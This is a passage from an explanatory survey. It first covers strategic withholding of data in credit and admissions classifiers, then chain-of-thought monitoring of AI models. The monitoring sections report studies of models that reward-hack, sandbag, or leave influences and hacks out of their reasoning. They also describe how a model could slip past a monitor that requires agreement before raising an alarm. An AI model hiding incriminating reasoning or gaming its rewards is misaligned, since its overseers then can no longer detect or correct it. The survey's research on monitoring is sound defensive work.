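Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced the data so that guessing was right half the time, and removed 20% of the values at random to create innocent blanks. The table shows accuracy in percent with four items per applicant. For the two ordinary methods, the first number is accuracy when applicants reveal everything and the second is accuracy when they hide whatever harms them. The truthful methods have the same accuracy in both cases.

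| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL-CLIMBING | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| MINCUT | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| IC-LR | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Fill blanks with typical values | 79.6 → 79.1 | 66.3 → 58.0 | 71.4 → 66.0 | 67.0 → 61.8 |
| Separate model for each set of available items | 80.8 → 54.5 | 63.1 → 50.8 | 67.0 → 51.1 | 66.5 → 59.0 |

HILL-CLIMBING was the most consistent method. MINCUT did no better than guessing on the Polish data, where all four items were continuous numbers, and IC-LR did no better than guessing on the Taiwanese data. Sorting values into ranges raised these two results to 69.2% and 64.6%. Filling blanks with typical values worked about as well as HILL-CLIMBING on the Australian and Polish data, because the typical values happened to count against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything.

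The benefit was larger when the classifiers used all the available items, which ranged from 15 in Australia to 64 in Poland. With values sorted into ranges, IC-LR reached 80.5%, 65.3%, 77.3% and 66.7% on the four datasets, in the order of the table. Filling in typical values was 0.4 to 3.0 points more accurate when applicants hid nothing, but 8 to 27 points less accurate when they hid something. MINCUT scored at most 55% with this many items.

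These tests assume that applicants know the classifier and hide exactly the right items, which probably overstates the harm to ordinary methods. They also assume that any blanks in the training data are innocent. A lender that trains on recent applications may already be using data from which people have hidden things, a case Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave to future work.

### Training against the most damaging deletions

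Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had earlier proposed a defence that makes no assumption about why data go missing. Their method, FDROP, trains a classifier as if an opponent could delete the K most useful features of every example. A feature here is a single input, such as a pixel or the count of a word in an email, and deleting it sets it to zero. If y is the correct class (+1 or −1), x_j is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight, then y w_j x_j is the feature's contribution to the correct answer. The training loss for one example is

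max(0, 1 − Σ_j y w_j x_j + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions. Suppose that K is 1 and three features contribute 3.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Without the largest, only 0.6 remains and the loss is 0.4. If the features contribute 1.2 each, 2.4 remains and the loss is zero. FDROP therefore favours classifiers that spread their reliance over many features.

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, using small training sets. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, FDROP's error rose less. On a public collection of emails, FDROP detected spam better even when nothing was missing. On emails from one author's mailbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 word features were gone, after which both methods did no better than always choosing the more common class. The deletions in the digit test were random,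 so it doesn't show how well FDROP resists an opponent. FDROP is also slower to train, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features.

FDROP's worst case only partly matches strategic hiding. FDROP prepares for the loss of the evidence that best supports the correct decision. Applicants who deserve rejection would hide that evidence, but applicants who deserve acceptance never would. Preparing for deserving applicants to lose their best evidence makes sense if sensors can break or an opponent wants any kind of error, but with loan applicants it may reduce accuracy for no benefit. FDROP also doesn't guarantee that applicants gain nothing by hiding evidence, and it protects against at most K deletions.

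### The cost of penalising or ignoring blanks

A classifier that penalises blanks harms people who lack the evidence through no fault of their own. Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They argue that this harm is partly unavoidable, because if a classifier accepted an applicant who gave no information, everyone could get accepted by hiding everything. Their experiment removed values at random, so it doesn't show what happens when one group has more blanks than another.

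People may also leave an item blank to protect their privacy. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) considers a health insurer that offers customers an optional fitness app. People who decline to share their data may be less fit on average, and an ordinary model can learn to charge them more for declining. In the paper's experiments, the average prediction for people who did not share data was up to almost 20% worse than their other information justified. For people who decline, Leemann and colleagues propose predicting the average outcome among everyone with the same basic information, including those who shared. People who share get a prediction based on all their data. The researchers prove that this method is at least as accurate as never using the optional data.

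The basic version of this rule assumes that people want accurate predictions, not favourable ones. For the original five applicants, it would count a blank as 60, so those with 20 and 40 would hide their scores. The college would then credit the five with an average of 72 instead of 60. A rule that treats blanks as average can remove the incentive to hide a low score only if it also raises everyone with a low score to the average.

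This conflict would ease if applicants could prove that they never took the test. The college could then credit the two who never took it with 60 and still count other blanks as 20. Colleges didn't ask for such proof in the admissions that McManus and colleagues studied.

A college could instead ignore the test. Applicants would then have no reason to hide their scores, but the college would give those who scored 20 and 100 the same credit. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) show that under broad assumptions a college never does worse by requiring scores, since it can decide how much weight to give them. In *Test-Optional Admissions* (2025), they suggest that colleges make scores optional because of social pressure, since a college that doesn't see a score faces less disagreement over whom it admits. McManus and colleagues found that students who had withheld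 their scores earned lower grades and fewer course credits in their first year, so colleges knew less about the students who were likely to need more support.

### Keeping the classifier secret

Applicants can hide the right items only if they have some idea of how the classifier works. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines whether keeping a classifier secret helps when people alter their data instead of withholding it. In the paper's model, people arrive one at a time and respond to an average of past classifiers, weighted towards recent ones. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes. One reason is that people who act on outdated information may change their data even when it doesn't help them, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn what their original data was.

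*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that telling applicants everything about a classifier isn't always best, and proposes a system that learns both a classifier and which information about it to publish. A truthful classifier doesn't depend on secrecy, because applicants can't do better than to reveal all their evidence, whether or not they know how it works.

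## Safety monitors that read a model's reasoning

Developers run automated monitors to catch AI models that misbehave, for example by cheating on a coding task. A monitor is often another language model, and it can read one or more of three channels: the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), the model's actions and answers (such as the commands it runs and the text it shows the user), and its internal activity (the numbers its layers compute as it works).

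Actions show what a model did, but often not why. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, its wrong answers do no harm in themselves and may look like honest mistakes. The model's internal activity presumably reflects the cause, but its chain of thought is easier to read because it is in ordinary language, and it sometimes states the plan outright. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call reading the chain of thought one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI. They cite a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

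The value of the reasoning for detecting misbehaviour is measured by uplift, the improvement over a monitor that sees only actions. If the action-only monitor detects 60% of misbehaviour and one that also reads the reasoning detects 85%, with equally many false alarms, the uplift is 25 percentage points. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes an early test on coding tasks. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. It performed much better with the reasoning than a monitor that had only the actions and outputs.

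This gain depends on what the model writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in a form the monitor can read. This condition fails if the reasoning is illegible or encoded, or if the model never writes it down. Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the model has no plan to deceive.

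### A limit on what reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor can gain from reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, and Y the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats its tests. They compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One reads the prompt and the reasoning, and the other reads only the prompt. The difference δ between their accuracies satisfies

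0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The conditional mutual information, I(Y;Z|X), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt does. If it is zero, reading the reasoning cannot make any monitor more accurate. If it is 0.005, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is not useful when this value is large. For a yes-or-no property, the value can reach 0.69, and the formula then allows a gain of more than 100 points.

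This baseline is weaker than an action-only monitor. If both monitors also see the model's output O, the same argument gives a limit of √(2 I(Y;Z|X,O)). Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, apart from chance. Under that assumption, the limit is zero, so an ideal monitor that already sees the output would gain nothing from the reasoning.

Reasoning can still help real monitors because they judge actions imperfectly, and a written plan to cheat is easier to spot than a few suspicious lines in a long program. Reasoning may also show properties that the output doesn't, such as the motive for a wrong answer. It also comes before the action, so the monitor has a chance to stop the action.

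Anwar and colleagues also show that the accuracy of a practical monitor differs from that of the ideal one by at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of the information gap and the elicitation error. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges the output even when it knows what the output will be. A larger monitor can reduce the elicitation error. Using the monitored model as its own monitor eliminates the information gap, but Davies and Bearman list collusion between a monitor and a model among the ways that monitoring can fail.

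Reasoning that reveals a lot about the output may still reveal nothing about the property of interest. The information splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

For example, the reasoning may describe how the model will structure a program without indicating that the program will bypass its tests. The description of the program's structure belongs to the second part and doesn't help the monitor.

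### Hints that the answer leaves out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured what a monitor misses if it reads only answers. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

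| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in 67.2% of cases, compared with 11.8% if it also read the reasoning. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Hints containing unauthorised information, which are the greater concern for safety monitoring, went unmentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in about 17% of cases, compared with 2.4% for hints giving a professor's opinion.

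The 11.8% figure is uncertain. Words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long, which would make the figure too low. The search also misses paraphrases, which would make it too high. Young counted every choice of the hinted wrong answer as influenced by the hint, but a model might have made some of these mistakes anyway, with no influence to disclose.

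### Failures when the task needs reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for answers that a model would have given anyway. Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives a certain answer when the prompt includes a piece of information, and p₀ the rate when it doesn't. At least this share of those answers must then have depended on the information:

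R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If π is the share of those answers whose reasoning presents the information as an influence, the monitorability score is the smaller of π/R and 1. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time with the patient's age and 40% without it, so R is 20%. If 2% of the correct answers come with reasoning that uses the age, the score is 2%/20%, or 0.1.

Emmons and colleagues had earlier offered a reassuring explanation for why models don't report some influences on their answers. If a model can answer without reasoning, its chain of thought may only justify an answer it has already reached, but if the task requires reasoning, the influences should appear in the text. To test this, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning.

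In one test, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about a patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and a clinical entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as an influence. A language model judged whether the reasoning used each fact, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels 93 to 95% of the time.

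The model might have needed reasoning for the laboratory values and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning from prompts that left out the fact being tested, either the patient's sex or the thyroxine entry, and cut it off where the model had settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from changing the course of the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it.

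These were harmless influences on models with at most 31 billion parameters. A slight bias can spread over many steps, while a complicated plan to cause harm may need a long stretch of reasoning devoted to it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when misbehaviour requires enough consecutive steps, which was probably true of the tasks Emmons and colleagues used.

### More computation for each word

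Looped models can do more of their work without writing it down, because they pass each piece of text through the same layers several times. Interest in this design grew after OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning. Outside observers have speculated that Astra is looped, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in a small open model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt gave the correct answer as the user's guess. The score measured how often the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on that guess, again allowing for correct answers the model would have given without it. For the results in the table, the researchers also told the model not to mention what determined its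 answer.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. The logic task had only 50 questions, and Ouro was the only suitable model family that allowed the number of loops to vary. Wang and colleagues also found that looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth, so the looped design alone doesn't explain Astra's decline.

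In three tasks, the prompt added a condition the model had to take into account. With more loops, scores based on reasoning hardly changed, but those based on actions dropped significantly. The gain from reading the reasoning can therefore grow even if the reasoning becomes no more informative.

### Training that acts on the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of a training signal that also responds to what a model writes in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

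During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while hacking was becoming more frequent and less visible.

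Google also examined a comparable run in which the training signal was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run. One small run isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere. The decline doesn't show that the model meant to conceal anything, because training can make certain words rarer without that intention. Training that penalises mentions of hacking is not truthful in the sense used for loan applicants, because revealing more leads to a worse outcome.

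Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the exposure changed the models' reasoning.

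A model's reasoning may stop revealing misbehavior even when training penalizes only its output. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes simple training environments in which models lost reward for admitting in their output that they had cheated. Their reasoning then stopped mentioning the cheating too.

Anwar and colleagues tested a possible remedy. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on hard mathematical problems, with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. A monitor's verdict on the reasoning also counted towards the reward. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and still exploit the grader. The researchers then added a reward based on

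log p(o|z,x) − log [(1/K) Σ_k p(o|z_k,x)]

Here, o is the model's answer, x is the problem and z is the reasoning before the answer. The z_k are the chains of thought from K = 16 attempts at the same problem. The reward is high if an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average attempt's, so reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer earns little. The added reward reduced the hacking and made the reasoning more informative, and the text remained readable. It doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals any particular kind of misbehaviour, because it raises the total information about the output, not specifically the part a monitor needs.

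### What a monitor can infer from silence

Reasoning that doesn't mention misbehaviour is weaker evidence of honesty when the model mentions its misbehaviour less often. Suppose that 10% of runs contain a hack and that honest runs never mention one. If the reasoning mentions 88.8% of hacks, as at the start of Google's run, a run without a mention has a 1.2% chance of containing a hack. If the reasoning mentions 63.6%, as at the end, the chance is 3.9%. If it never mentions them, the chance is 10%, the same as without reading the reasoning.

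The text of a silent run may look the same in all three cases. A monitor calibrated at the start of training would keep treating silence as strong evidence of honesty even after silence had become much weaker evidence. A monitor should therefore not rate a silent run as less suspicious than the actions alone would justify, unless the developer has recent evidence of how often the model reports such behaviour.

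Assuming the worst about a silent model isn't a good rule either. The unravelling that forces sellers to disclose depends on buyers knowing that sellers have something to disclose, but a model that did nothing wrong has nothing to report, like an applicant who never took the test. If the monitor flagged every silent run in the example, at least 90% of its alarms would be false.

Monitors can handle missing reasoning more easily than reasoning that looks complete but omits one step. If all the reasoning is missing, the monitor can detect this and rely on the model's actions. But it can overlook a single omitted step, just as an agent can overlook missing rows in a table that still has enough data to produce a total.

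These experiments compare what models write, or compare monitors with access to different information. None tests what a monitor infers from missing reasoning. A direct test would show the same monitor the same actions with the original reasoning, with no reasoning, and with only the incriminating passage removed. If the monitor rated the edited version as less suspicious than the actions alone, it would be treating the lack of incriminating reasoning as evidence that the model had done nothing wrong. Including honest runs would show whether a more cautious monitor raised too many false alarms.

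### False alarms and internal activity

The monitorability scores don't measure false alarms, in which a model's reasoning names a fact that didn't influence its answer. A model that named every fact as an influence would get a perfect score. Bürger and colleagues explain that their experiments can't reliably identify facts that had no influence, because a fact may leave the rate of one answer unchanged and still affect the others.

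False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour is presumably rare. If it occurred in one run in 1,000, and a reasoning monitor caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

A model's internal activity could provide a second signal when its reasoning shows no sign of misbehaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second monitor reads this activity, catches half of all misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If the monitors make independent errors, the results depend on how the developer combines the two monitors.

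| Rule for raising an alarm | Caught with the usual reasoning | Caught if the reasoning is silent | False alarms per 1,000 honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor alone | 80% | 0% | 10 |
| Both monitors agree | 40% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Either monitor | 90% | 50% | 20 |

Requiring both monitors to flag a run nearly eliminates false alarms, but a model can then avoid detection by leaving the problem out of its reasoning. Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a run can still catch a model that does this, but it produces twice as many false alarms as the reasoning monitor alone. A developer could make those false alarms less disruptive by using the first alarm to trigger a closer inspection instead of stopping the model.

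Monitors of a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable enough to replace monitoring of its reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that his team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

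The two signals may also fail together. In the tests for mirages and false details, classifiers given only the text sometimes did almost as well as those given internal activity. A monitor that mainly detects suspicious wording through internal activity would lose its signal when the wording disappeared, so developers should test it on cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the misbehaviour. Penalising a model during training whenever this monitor raised an alarm might weaken the second signal too.

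### Reporting accuracy without each channel

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well monitoring works with actions alone, with reasoning alone and with everything available. They want separate results for each type of threat, including a case in which the reasoning is biased.

Davies and Bearman's audit covers disclosures by three developers up to mid-October 2026. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has reported how much access to a model's reasoning improves monitoring. Anthropic compares monitors with and without that access on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Google DeepMind reports results for monitors that read actions, reasoning or both. But the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, and they rely mostly on private tests, so outsiders can't compare the gains directly or easily check them. Davies and Bearman therefore also recommend giving qualified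 outside evaluators access to the raw reasoning.

The gain in detection from reading a model's reasoning can mislead when reported alone. Suppose detection is 60% with actions alone and 85% with the reasoning added, and this 25-point gain later falls to 10. If the new rates are 60% and 70%, the reasoning has become less useful. If they are 75% and 85%, the action-only monitor has improved and overall detection hasn't fallen. Readers can distinguish these cases only if both rates are published.

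An average gain can also hide the fact that a model's reasoning leaves out some hacks. Suppose an action-only monitor catches half of all hacks, whether or not the reasoning mentions them, and a full monitor also catches every hack the reasoning mentions. With the shares of mentioned hacks from Google's run, the full monitor would catch 94% of all hacks at the start and 82% at the end. The average gain would still be 32 percentage points at the end, but the gain on unmentioned hacks would be zero throughout. Developers should report results for unmentioned hacks separately.

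The action-only result should also come from the monitor that the developer uses, with its reasoning input blanked. Like the classifiers that Sui and colleagues tested without images, a monitor trained on both reasoning and actions could do worse without the reasoning than one that had never used it. Testing a separate monitor built for actions alone would not reveal this weakness. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) states that the company is preparing for the possibility of losing the reasoning, despite its large investment in chain-of-thought monitoring.
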